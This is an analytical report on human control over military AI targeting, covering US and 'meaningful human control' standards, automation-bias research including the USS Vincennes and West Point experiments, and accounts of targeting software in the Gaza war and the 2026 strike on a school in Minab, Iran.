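The US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It says how developers must design and test a weapon but does not define "appropriate". A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Human Rights Watch criticised the department in 2023 for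 leaving the phrase as ambiguous as it had been in 2012.

| | Meaningful human control | Appropriate levels of human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | ICRAC's version comes close to requiring it | Not required |
| Ability to intervene | Required in three of the four proposals | Operators must be able to switch functions off, but not necessarily in time to stop a given attack |
| Knowledge | Ranges from sufficient information to full awareness of the target area | A display that lets trained operators make informed decisions |
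| Software that only advises | The proposals mostly concern weapons; DiNapoli would include target development | Covered only as part of a weapon system |
| Left open | How much control is meaningful | How much judgment is appropriate, and at what stage |

The American standard is less strict than people often think. The directive does not mandate human involvement in all operational engagements of AI systems, although *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) says it does. As the defence website War on the Rocks points out, the words "human in the loop" do not appear in the document, and its drafters left them out on purpose. A system that searches the valley for launchers all night could meet the US standard if it passed its tests, senior officials approved it and its commander used it lawfully. It would not meet ICRAC's standard, because no commander would deliberate about any of the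 targets.

It might meet DiNapoli's definition, under which control is generally meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape" what the system does. People can do this as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and less involvement in one of these roles requires more in another. He thinks that the United States rejected the term "meaningful human control" because it read "control" too narrowly, at times as manual control, and that the Pentagon already applies a version of the standard, though disjointedly. His version is therefore closer to US policy than to ICRAC's version, although he and ICRAC use the same term.

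They disagree about whether control before an attack can replace control during it. In defence of early control, DiNapoli quotes an argument that when the C-RAM gun is in automatic mode, the engineers who wrote its rules have made the targeting decision and the gun merely carries it out. This is persuasive for mortar shells, which are as easy to describe in advance as missiles. But no engineer could have decided in advance whether to attack a truck beside an occupied farmhouse. The ICRC doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for minimal or no control when the weapon selects its targets.

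DiNapoli defends the vagueness of "meaningful human control" by comparing it to the "reasonable person" of negligence law, and quotes the law professor Charlie Trumbull, who notes that the law of war already relies on terms such as "feasible precautions". Vague standards can work well when someone applies them publicly to case after case, as courts have done with the reasonable person. Most decisions about targeting software are secret, so neither "meaningful human control" nor "feasible precautions" is likely to become clearer that way soon.

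### Control before the final approval

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University think human control should not depend on the final approval. In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), they argue, much as Rosen and Anderson-Samways do, that software may already have narrowed the options by the time a person is asked to approve a strike, for instance by positioning forces. Because requiring approval for every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive, they would instead build the commander's intent into the software as constraints and priorities that apply throughout. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a Canadian policy brief, calls the underlying problem "distributed agency", meaning that people and machines shape a decision together.

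For the launcher, earlier control would mean choices about data, thresholds and aims. A commander could bar the software from nominating anything from footage more than five minutes old, or require a higher score near houses. The commander could also choose the aim, since software set to find vehicles that threaten the town will produce a different list from software set to find as many enemy vehicles as possible. Each of these choices affects every later nomination, whereas a refusal at the end affects only one.

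Annett and Giordano also sketch the idea mathematically. They describe a system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), where f is how fast something changes. The commander's intent and legal limits change slowly, while reactions to events on the ground change fast. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part of the spectrum according to the mission and the acceptable risk, and the result is the system's actual behaviour, S(f). For example, a rule against strikes near occupied houses is at the slow end and should hold however the situation changes. Switching to another weapon when the truck moves would be at the fast end. The sketch conveys the idea but is not yet a method. Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure A(f) in a real system or how to turn an order such as "protect the town" into a W(f), and they report no tests.

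*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025), an earlier version of their proposal, kept more of the final approval. It would have required immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and engaging targets, on the ground that only people can weigh proportionality. That argument still holds. A commander can write a rule about houses in advance, but nobody can list everything that might matter at the farm, and a rule about families helps only if a sensor detects the family. Early control can keep bad nominations off the list, but a person still has to review the ones that remain.

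The main objection to relying on early control is that it spreads responsibility so widely that nobody bears it. Suppose a missile hits a tractor. A contractor trained the detector, a staff officer set the threshold, the commander chose the aim and a supervisor saw nothing wrong, so each can blame the others. Annett and Giordano concede much of this in *Losing the Loop*, writing that authority at high levels of autonomy is "diffused across designers, commanders, and operators" and that the system's actions become harder to attribute.

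DiNapoli believes responsibility can follow control. In his example, a commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat, and a civilian dies. If several men in the area wore blue hats, the fault lies mainly with those who gave the drone its instructions. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the fault may lie with the people who designed or tested the drone. Assigning responsibility this way works when investigators can find out which error occurred and look beyond the person nearest to it. After the *McCain* collision, the Navy charged the ship's captain and a chief petty officer. ProPublica reported in 2019 that nobody responsible for developing or deploying the steering system had faced known consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls an operator who absorbs the blame this way a "moral crumple zone".

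DiNapoli's approach would be more workable with a record of who set each threshold, who changed it and what every reviewer saw. Annett and Giordano propose keeping such logs and requiring human checkpoints when the stakes pass a defined level. Together, these measures answer the objection better than early control alone, because the checkpoint makes one person responsible for a decision and the log shows how much information that person had.

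### Designing for a real decision

The simplest improvement is to show the reviewer more than a conclusion. For the launcher, a useful screen would include the footage, the time of the last sighting, the other objects the truck might be and the detector's error rate in similar terrain and weather. It would also offer choices besides yes and no, such as watching for ten more minutes or sending another drone. However, Sterz and colleagues report that while confidence scores and training can help people oversee a system, the benefits are inconsistent.

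Reviewers can also be asked to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Someone who first reads the machine's label, "launcher," will tend to notice the tubes on the truck and overlook the irrigation ditch beside it. Forcing people to think about a case first seems to reduce this effect, though users like such systems less. Recording a judgement first also takes time, which is a reason to begin with fewer target nominations.

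A second reviewer helps only if the unit adds staff. In the invented example, if the same ten people gave each of the 1,000 nominations two separate reviews, they would have 3.6 minutes per review. If each review independently caught a quarter of the mistakes, the two together would catch about 44%, less than the 50% that one unhurried reviewer catches. Real reviewers would do worse still if both saw the same misleading label, because they would tend to miss the same mistakes.

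Software can also sort cases by how uncertain they are. With a technique called conformal prediction, a program gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set is "launcher or irrigation truck", the case goes to a person. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who chose from such sets made more accurate decisions on some tasks. In the civilian version, a set with only one label needs no human decision, but a targeting unit could use the sets only to decide which cases people should examine longest. The 95% probability depends on new cases resembling the ones developers used to calibrate the program, and an enemy may try to prevent that by disguising launchers as farm equipment.

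Limiting the number of nominations deals most directly with the problem in the example. Sterz and colleagues suggest letting the person in charge slow the system's output, but do not test the idea. If a unit finds that its reviewers need 7.2 minutes on each nomination to catch half of the mistakes, ten of them can handle 1,000 nominations in a shift, and the rest have to wait. During that wait, some real launchers will drive away or fire. A commander under attack will want to lift the limit, so the unit should decide in advance who may do so and for how long. It should also estimate how many more wrong targets its reviewers would approve with the limit lifted.

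## How people respond to machine advice

People who review a machine's recommendations can make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is following machine advice when the available evidence shows that it is wrong, such as approving a strike on a tractor because the software labels it a launcher. Algorithm aversion is rejecting machine advice when it is right. For example, an officer might dismiss a correct label and leave a real launcher free to fire on a town.

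Automation bias can lead to errors of commission or omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did when they shot down the British Tornado. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a civilian case from 2016, when Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver, who had been watching a film, died in the collision.

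*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people don't look at readily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The two forms need different remedies. Putting the footage next to the machine's label for a vehicle may help an officer who hasn't looked at the footage, but not one who saw a tractor and still trusted a label that said otherwise.

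### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter jets also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser hit the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's memories with the data tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system.

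According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily inside its assigned air corridor and sent only the ordinary identification code the control tower had given it. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* said crews on two nearby US frigates also saw it flying level or climbing.

The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them. The mistake began when a sailor responsible for identifying aircraft picked up, just once, a military code that Iranian F-14s had used. He had left his equipment pointed at the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. From then on, the air-defence team treated the airliner as an F-14.

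When the Airbus was less than 30 kilometres away, another sailor began reporting that it was descending, although the altitude reading available on his console was rising. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the report on without checking his own console. The captain, Will Rogers, was concentrating on the gunboats and using a large screen that could not show altitude. He had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The airliner was still climbing when the missiles struck it at 13,500 feet.

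Navy medical specialists suggested that the sailor who reported the descent had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. A later explanation, repeated in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, is that Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a US jet that was descending. On this account, the captain asked about the old number and received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The investigation found that no other aircraft had shared the airliner's final track number, but the captain could still have asked about the earlier one.

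The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and not answering warnings. The investigating admiral concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system.

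Researchers often cite the *Vincennes* as a case of people wrongly rejecting a machine. Kahn and colleagues write in their 2024 study that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, and the 2026 paper on officer cadets makes a similar claim. Crowe's review contradicts this. Aegis measured the airliner's height and course correctly, but the crew had to identify the type of aircraft, which the system's makers had never advertised it as able to do.

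The crew therefore failed to read correct altitude data, rather than rejecting a correct identification. They also accepted a military code from their equipment without checking it against the altitude, which looks more like weak automation bias. The same people can trust one output of a machine too much and another too little within a few minutes.

Training did not prevent either kind of disaster. According to the 2024 study, the Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default mode for Patriot, and its crews learned to trust the system. The Navy instead assigned several sailors to identify each aircraft and taught them that the equipment could fail, and its crews learned to trust one another. On the *Vincennes*, the air-warfare officer believed the report that the aircraft was descending because he thought the people making it were reliable.

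### The nine-country experiment

Experiments can measure how often people make the mistakes seen in accidents. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of military aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy.

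Everyone began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they had been right. Ten test rounds followed, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft and some features partly or fully hidden. After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice labeled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They read that this adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. They could then keep or change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice and could not change their answer.

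The advice was right or wrong at random, so an adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than one described as still in training, though participants could not know this.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from quiz questions, familiarity with the subject, and experience of programming and of products that use AI. In their statistical model, people changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time if they had the least background, 25% if they had some, and 16% if they had the most. This fits their theory that people with some background know enough to feel confident about AI but too little to recognise its limits.

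The curve measures how often people changed their answers, not whether they relied too much on the advice. Someone who switches from a wrong answer to the right one has used the advice well. Better evidence of good judgement comes from a group who had scored poorly in practice. In that group, only about half of the relevant switches by people with little background in AI were from a wrong answer to a right one, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

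The curve is also less certain at high levels of AI knowledge than in the middle, because few participants knew much about AI. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The study supports the idea that people with a little knowledge of AI tend to rely on it more, but it is weaker evidence about experts.

Confidence also affected how often participants changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right did so 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. People who trusted AI more than average were much more likely to follow the adviser when it was described as well tested. The description made less difference to people who distrusted AI.

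### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, the same researchers worked with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point to give this test to cadets there. They emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the test for a very small amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

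| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer, according to the text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed their answer, according to the tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed after advice described as well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed after advice described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
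| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where it was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the public in both sets of figures the paper gives. The paper defines a switch as a final answer that differs from the first, but the rates in its tables are about twice those in its text. The tables leave out the rounds without advice, but including them would lower the cadets' rate only from 14% to about 12%. The paper doesn't explain the rest of the gap.

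Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds, or 3.9%, but that total includes many rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. A better measure of automation bias is how often people followed the advice when it was wrong. The paper's model estimates that cadets did so about one time in 12, and the public more than one time in six.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much less useful. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected right advice in 229 of the same 516 rounds, nearly the same share as the public. But if the AI was right in about half of those rounds, as the random design implies, cadets rejected right advice almost nine times out of ten. That rate is probably so high because the count includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of AI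 from confidence in one's first answer, so it gives little support to their conclusion that aversion was more common than automation bias.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets have better-calibrated trust in AI than the public. One reason to think so is that cadets switched almost twice as often when they read that the adviser was well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets responded sensibly to what they knew, but the description was unrelated to the advice's accuracy. The result therefore also suggests that false assurances about a product's testing could make careful officers rely on it too much.

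Much of the cadets' advantage could come simply from a general tendency to stick with their first answer. People who seldom change their minds will seldom follow bad advice, but they will also ignore some good advice. Cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the public and followed wrong advice about 46% as often. Sticking with their first answer served them well because they were good at the task, while the public's score of 52% in practice was close to what guessing would give.

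The paper suggests that military education and training with AI may have helped. Its model does not directly support the part about AI. Being a cadet predicted whether a person followed wrong advice, but background in AI, practice score and trust in AI did not. The difference between cadets and others could come from military training, the academy's selection of students, the cadets' motivation, or something else that the survey did not measure.

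### From a classroom to a war

Cadets are future officers, but most have never had to make a decision like this under fire or after a night without sleep. The survey took them about 12 minutes and put no lives at risk, so their answers may not show how officers would act in combat. The crew of the *Vincennes* were experienced sailors, but during a gun battle they got an aircraft's altitude wrong even though their consoles showed it correctly.

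Timing also affects the comparison between the cadets and the public. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used chatbots. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because the task did not change and the average person still knows little about AI. Their argument is reasonable for recognising aircraft, but less so for deciding how much to trust an AI adviser.

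Participants in the aircraft task could check the answer, in the easier rounds by comparing the wings and tail with a guide. No such guide can settle whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, or whether the danger to a family in a farmhouse is excessive. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. Reassuring results do not always apply to other types either. A cadet who can resist a wrong label on an aircraft may still accept a well-written but false summary from a language model.

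Participants also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an analyst using targeting software usually sees the machine's label first. The experiment may therefore underestimate automation bias in real targeting. It also could not measure errors of omission, because participants saw every aircraft they had to judge. Analysts who look mostly at what software has marked may never see a launcher that the software missed.

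### Why better software can hide more mistakes

In the experiment the advice was wrong about half the time, but a system that armed forces use should be wrong much less often. Greater accuracy can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 200 labels in a row without finding a mistake has less reason to keep looking and may stop.

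More accurate software can lead reviewers to approve more wrong targets if their attention falls enough. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and alert reviewers miss a fifth of the mistakes. They approve 20 wrong targets. An improved version is wrong about only 30 of 1,000, but reviewers trust it more and miss four-fifths of its mistakes, so they approve 24 wrong targets.

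In this example, the better software does more harm than the worse software only if reviewers miss more than two-thirds of its mistakes. If they missed half, they would approve 15 wrong targets, and the better software would be worth using. The research on automation bias therefore supports measuring how reviewers and software perform together, but it doesn't justify choosing worse software.

The danger is greater when conditions change. If snow raises the improved software's error rate back to 10% and the reviewers still miss four-fifths of the mistakes, they will approve 80 wrong targets, four times as many as with the original software. They relaxed because the software was accurate in good weather, and they may not notice that its accuracy has dropped until someone investigates the strikes.

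### What officers say about AI

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed serving officers about hypothetical military uses of AI. The officers were students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, further into their careers than cadets. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports that their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations.

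The Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* describes a survey about using AI on the battlefield that varied nine features of the technology, including its purpose and oversight. Lushenko's (2024) Brookings Institution article, also titled *Trust but verify*, reports that service members questioned the merits of working with such machines in a war against a major power. Their doubts could be healthy caution or the beginning of algorithm aversion, because opinions about imagined systems cannot show whether an officer would reject correct advice from a real one.

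In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) reports that officers may also approve systems they distrust, and calls this a serious problem. If they do, asking them whether they trust a system will not show what they will do with it. In the West Point study, too, stated trust in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

There is much less evidence on how serving operators behave. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They call for similar tests on non-commissioned officers, other services, and mid-career and late-career officers.

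### Training and displays

After the *Vincennes* disaster, the investigators recommended an option to show altitude on the large screen, and identification equipment that would follow a selected aircraft instead of continuing to listen near the airport. They also suggested flying some target drones along airliner routes, close to simulated enemies, so that crews would practise holding their fire. These changes address specific errors, but the investigation came too early to test whether they worked.

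Warnings alone may achieve little. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made alerts more prominent and could suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update included no training, and drivers could easily ignore the written instructions. US regulators opened a new investigation four months later. Kahn and colleagues wrote in their 2024 study that the effect of the changes was still unclear.

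Designs that make people check the evidence themselves are more promising. The cadet study cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that these designs work best, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For example, an analyst might have to mark a suspected launcher's tubes in the footage before the approval button becomes active, and failing to find them would be a reason to doubt the label.

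A unit that tries such a change should measure both how many wrong nominations reviewers catch and how many correct ones they reject. The ten reviewers in the earlier example caught 50 of 100 wrong nominations and rejected 45 of 900 correct ones. Suppose that after a lecture on the dangers of AI they catch 70 wrong nominations but reject 180 correct ones. Fewer wrong targets get through, but the reviewers may just have become more suspicious of all nominations. If they caught 70 and still rejected only 45 correct ones, they would have become better at telling good advice from bad.

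## Decision support in the Gaza and Iran wars

Officers used decision-support systems to prepare attacks on thousands of targets in Gaza from October 2023 and in Iran from February 2026. Neither Israel nor the United States has published how many mistakes its reviewers caught. Most of what outsiders know about the reviews comes from soldiers and officials who spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military and Palantir dispute important parts of it.

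### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel, one of Israel's two best-known targeting systems, recommended buildings and other structures in Gaza as targets. The other, Lavender, scored people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, according to officers who used it.

The Israeli military has acknowledged Gospel. In November 2023 it described a "target factory" that worked around the clock, in which the software rapidly extracted intelligence and recommended targets to an analyst. The goal was for the machine's recommendation to match the analyst's identification completely. Such a match is reassuring only if analysts reach their own judgment before they see the recommendation.

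Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet before the war that analysts used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year. He said that in the fighting of May 2021 a machine produced 100 a day, and Israeli forces attacked half of them. These figures don't show how many of the targets were correct.

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers, whose accounts appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and on the Hebrew site Local Call. They said the system learned from data on known militants, searched surveillance data on almost everyone in Gaza for similar features, and gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Suspicious features included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing address often, which people also do when they flee bombing.

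Someone has to choose the score at which a person is nominated as a target. The officers said that superiors kept asking for more targets, and that the army attacked people with lower scores on days when too few scored high enough. At its peak, the system had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% had links to an armed group. The army then approved wide use of the lists. If the other 10% were errors and the rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake.

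That number is uncertain. If the sample held 300 names, chance alone could plausibly put the true number of mistakes anywhere between about 2,400 and 5,000. The definition of a correct result matters more. The officers said that the army sometimes defined a Hamas operative loosely, and that the system then flagged police officers and civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample also used a loose definition, they would have counted some of these as correct. The error rate would also have risen whenever the army lowered the cut-off.

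One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name and approving dozens a day. Reviewers mainly checked that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women. This could catch the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother. At 20 seconds each, ten reviewers could review all 37,000 names in under 21 hours.

The Israeli military told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces can attack, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

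This is partly a dispute about words, because a database that combines sources can also be used to produce scores. But the denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. In it, the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find members of armed groups in the 2021 fighting. He also said people made the decisions.

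The two accounts of the reviews conflict less than they seem to, because the officers described what they did in the first weeks and the military described what its directives require. A Washington Post report from December 2024 partly explains the gap. It said that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one when the war began. A soldier told the newspaper that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any such confirmation. The military rejected the allegations and said that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. If the newspaper's sources are right, the army weakened its requirement for independent evidence just as the number of targets rose.

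### What the software got wrong and what commanders allowed

Commanders decided how many civilians an officer could kill along with a militant, a question that even a perfect list of militants would not have settled. The officers who spoke to +972 said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant in the first weeks, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The military replied that it assesses each target individually and does not strike when the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

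The New York Times investigated the limits on civilian deaths, interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike, even on low-ranking fighters. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they were lawful. By this account, commanders raised the limit about two weeks before the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists, so the lists did not cause the change.

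A hypothetical example compares the harm from misidentifying targets with the harm from a loose limit on bystander deaths. Suppose an air force attacks 100 men at home, ten of them wrongly identified as militants, and each strike kills four bystanders on average. The strikes kill 410 people who were not militants. With perfect identification, the air force would attack only 90 men and kill 360 bystanders, saving 50 lives. If it instead kept the same software but tightened the limit so that each strike killed one bystander on average, it would kill 110 people who were not militants, saving 300 lives.

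But software also affects the number of strikes. If analysts working by hand could have named only ten men in the same time, the same limit and error rate would have led to about 41 such deaths. A high limit therefore does more damage when the list is long.

Two other programs had a more direct effect on bystanders. One, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed man came home. Commanders chose to attack men at home because they were easier to find there, but tracking thousands of men at once required software. According to the officers, it was also commanders, not a program, who chose to use unguided bombs on junior militants to save the more expensive precision bombs.

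The other program estimated how many civilians were in a building. If half of a neighbourhood's residents had left, it counted a house with ten residents as holding five. This is reasonable as an average across many houses, but families tend to leave or stay together, so a given house might hold ten people or none. The army attacked when the man came home, and his return suggests that his family was there too. An officer who approved a strike expecting five deaths could therefore kill ten. The formula causes this error, but people chose it and could have checked the house.

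Sources for a +972 investigation published in November 2023 said that the file on each target stated how many civilians an attack would probably kill. When an officer read that estimate and approved the strike, those deaths were a foreseen result of the decision rather than a software error.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began their war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The figure appears in a Bloomberg News investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), whose sources include officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into one of the strikes. The US military later put the total for the first weeks at 13,000, according to Lebanon 24's *تقرير أميركي*, an Arabic summary of an article in *The Atlantic*.

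The time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets, including working out how each fits the operation's aims, is better evidence of the software's effect than the rate of strikes. This work used to take staff hours. Officials told Bloomberg that, before the attack on Iran, Palantir's Maven platform condensed much of it into several minutes. The rate of strikes is poor evidence of how fast anyone chose the targets because it depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready, and because planners had prepared the first day's list in advance, partly from records that were years old.

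Less is publicly known about the use of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use it. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The 18th Airborne Corps had used the same phrase in 2022 for the locations it passed to Ukraine. These points can still influence which places officers examine first.

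Officials say people made the decisions. Under US doctrine, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews all handle a target before a strike. Later reviewers receive the initial intelligence through the Maven platform, so an error in it reaches the lawyer and the commander.

### The school in Minab

Shajareh Tayyebeh was a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It taught boys on one floor and girls on the other. The building stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. The war began on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. At about 11 a.m., after news of attacks on Tehran, the staff decided to close the school and began phoning parents. Many parents had not yet arrived when missiles struck the area at about 11:22.

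Two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school building and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century.

Counts of the dead still differ. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. It also reports an independent count of 157 dead, including 123 children. Fifteen of the children were six years old. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175. In July, the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted that there was still no final account of what had happened.

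Planners had put the site on the target list as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the missiles had hit their intended point of impact, the school. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission ruled out both an errant missile and damage from an attack on the neighbouring base.

The building had been a school for about ten years, and the school had a website. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances cut it off from the base. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

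The age of the targeting images is less clear. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing Bloomberg and the New York Times, reports that officials relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But by early 2019, seven years before the strike, commercial images already showed the pitch and the painted walls. Either the targeting images were older than that, or they were too coarse to show these details, or someone looked at the school and did not recognise it. Software that warns about old images would help with the first problem but might not help with the other two.

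Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the Minab school strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, better detection of outdated records would not have been enough, because someone also had to be willing to delay striking a target until an analyst had checked it.

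The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first assault to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which left less time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-protection units, cutting several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all. US Central Command, which carried out the strike, had its team cut from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and officials told Bloomberg it was unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

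US forces may have had another chance to stop during the day. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, found that the first nine strikes on the area took about a minute and a half. More followed at around 2:30 in the afternoon, some 40 minutes after Iranian media began reporting a hit on a girls' school. The group argues that US forces could have reassessed the site before attacking it again. The targeting cycle includes an assessment step for this purpose, but no public account explains what Central Command staff knew by the time of the later strikes.

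### The investigations

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran in early March, and said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. On 11 March several American news organisations reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault. The Washington Post (2026) wrote that the strike probably resulted from an intelligence error. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

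The full Pentagon investigation began that month. Its findings reached Central Command in April, according to CNN. An official said the delay since then was because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, conceded that the inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile.

By September, officials said the report was nearly complete. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the elections, while the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions that would force its release. The report was still unpublished at the end of November.

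The UN mission published its own report in September, after interviewing 73 people and studying satellite images, photographs and videos. According to the Times of Israel's *UN mission*, it concluded that the US failure to update its databases and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission is an investigative body, not a court, and the US government rejected its findings. In a legal critique, *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) wrote that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

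### Whether AI caused the Minab strike

The Los Angeles Times, the Straits Times and the Free Press Journal all reported that AI contributed to the strike, but their articles rely on the same Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg's reporters spoke to officials directly involved in the Pentagon inquiry, which makes the account credible, but the officials were anonymous and said they could not share everything.

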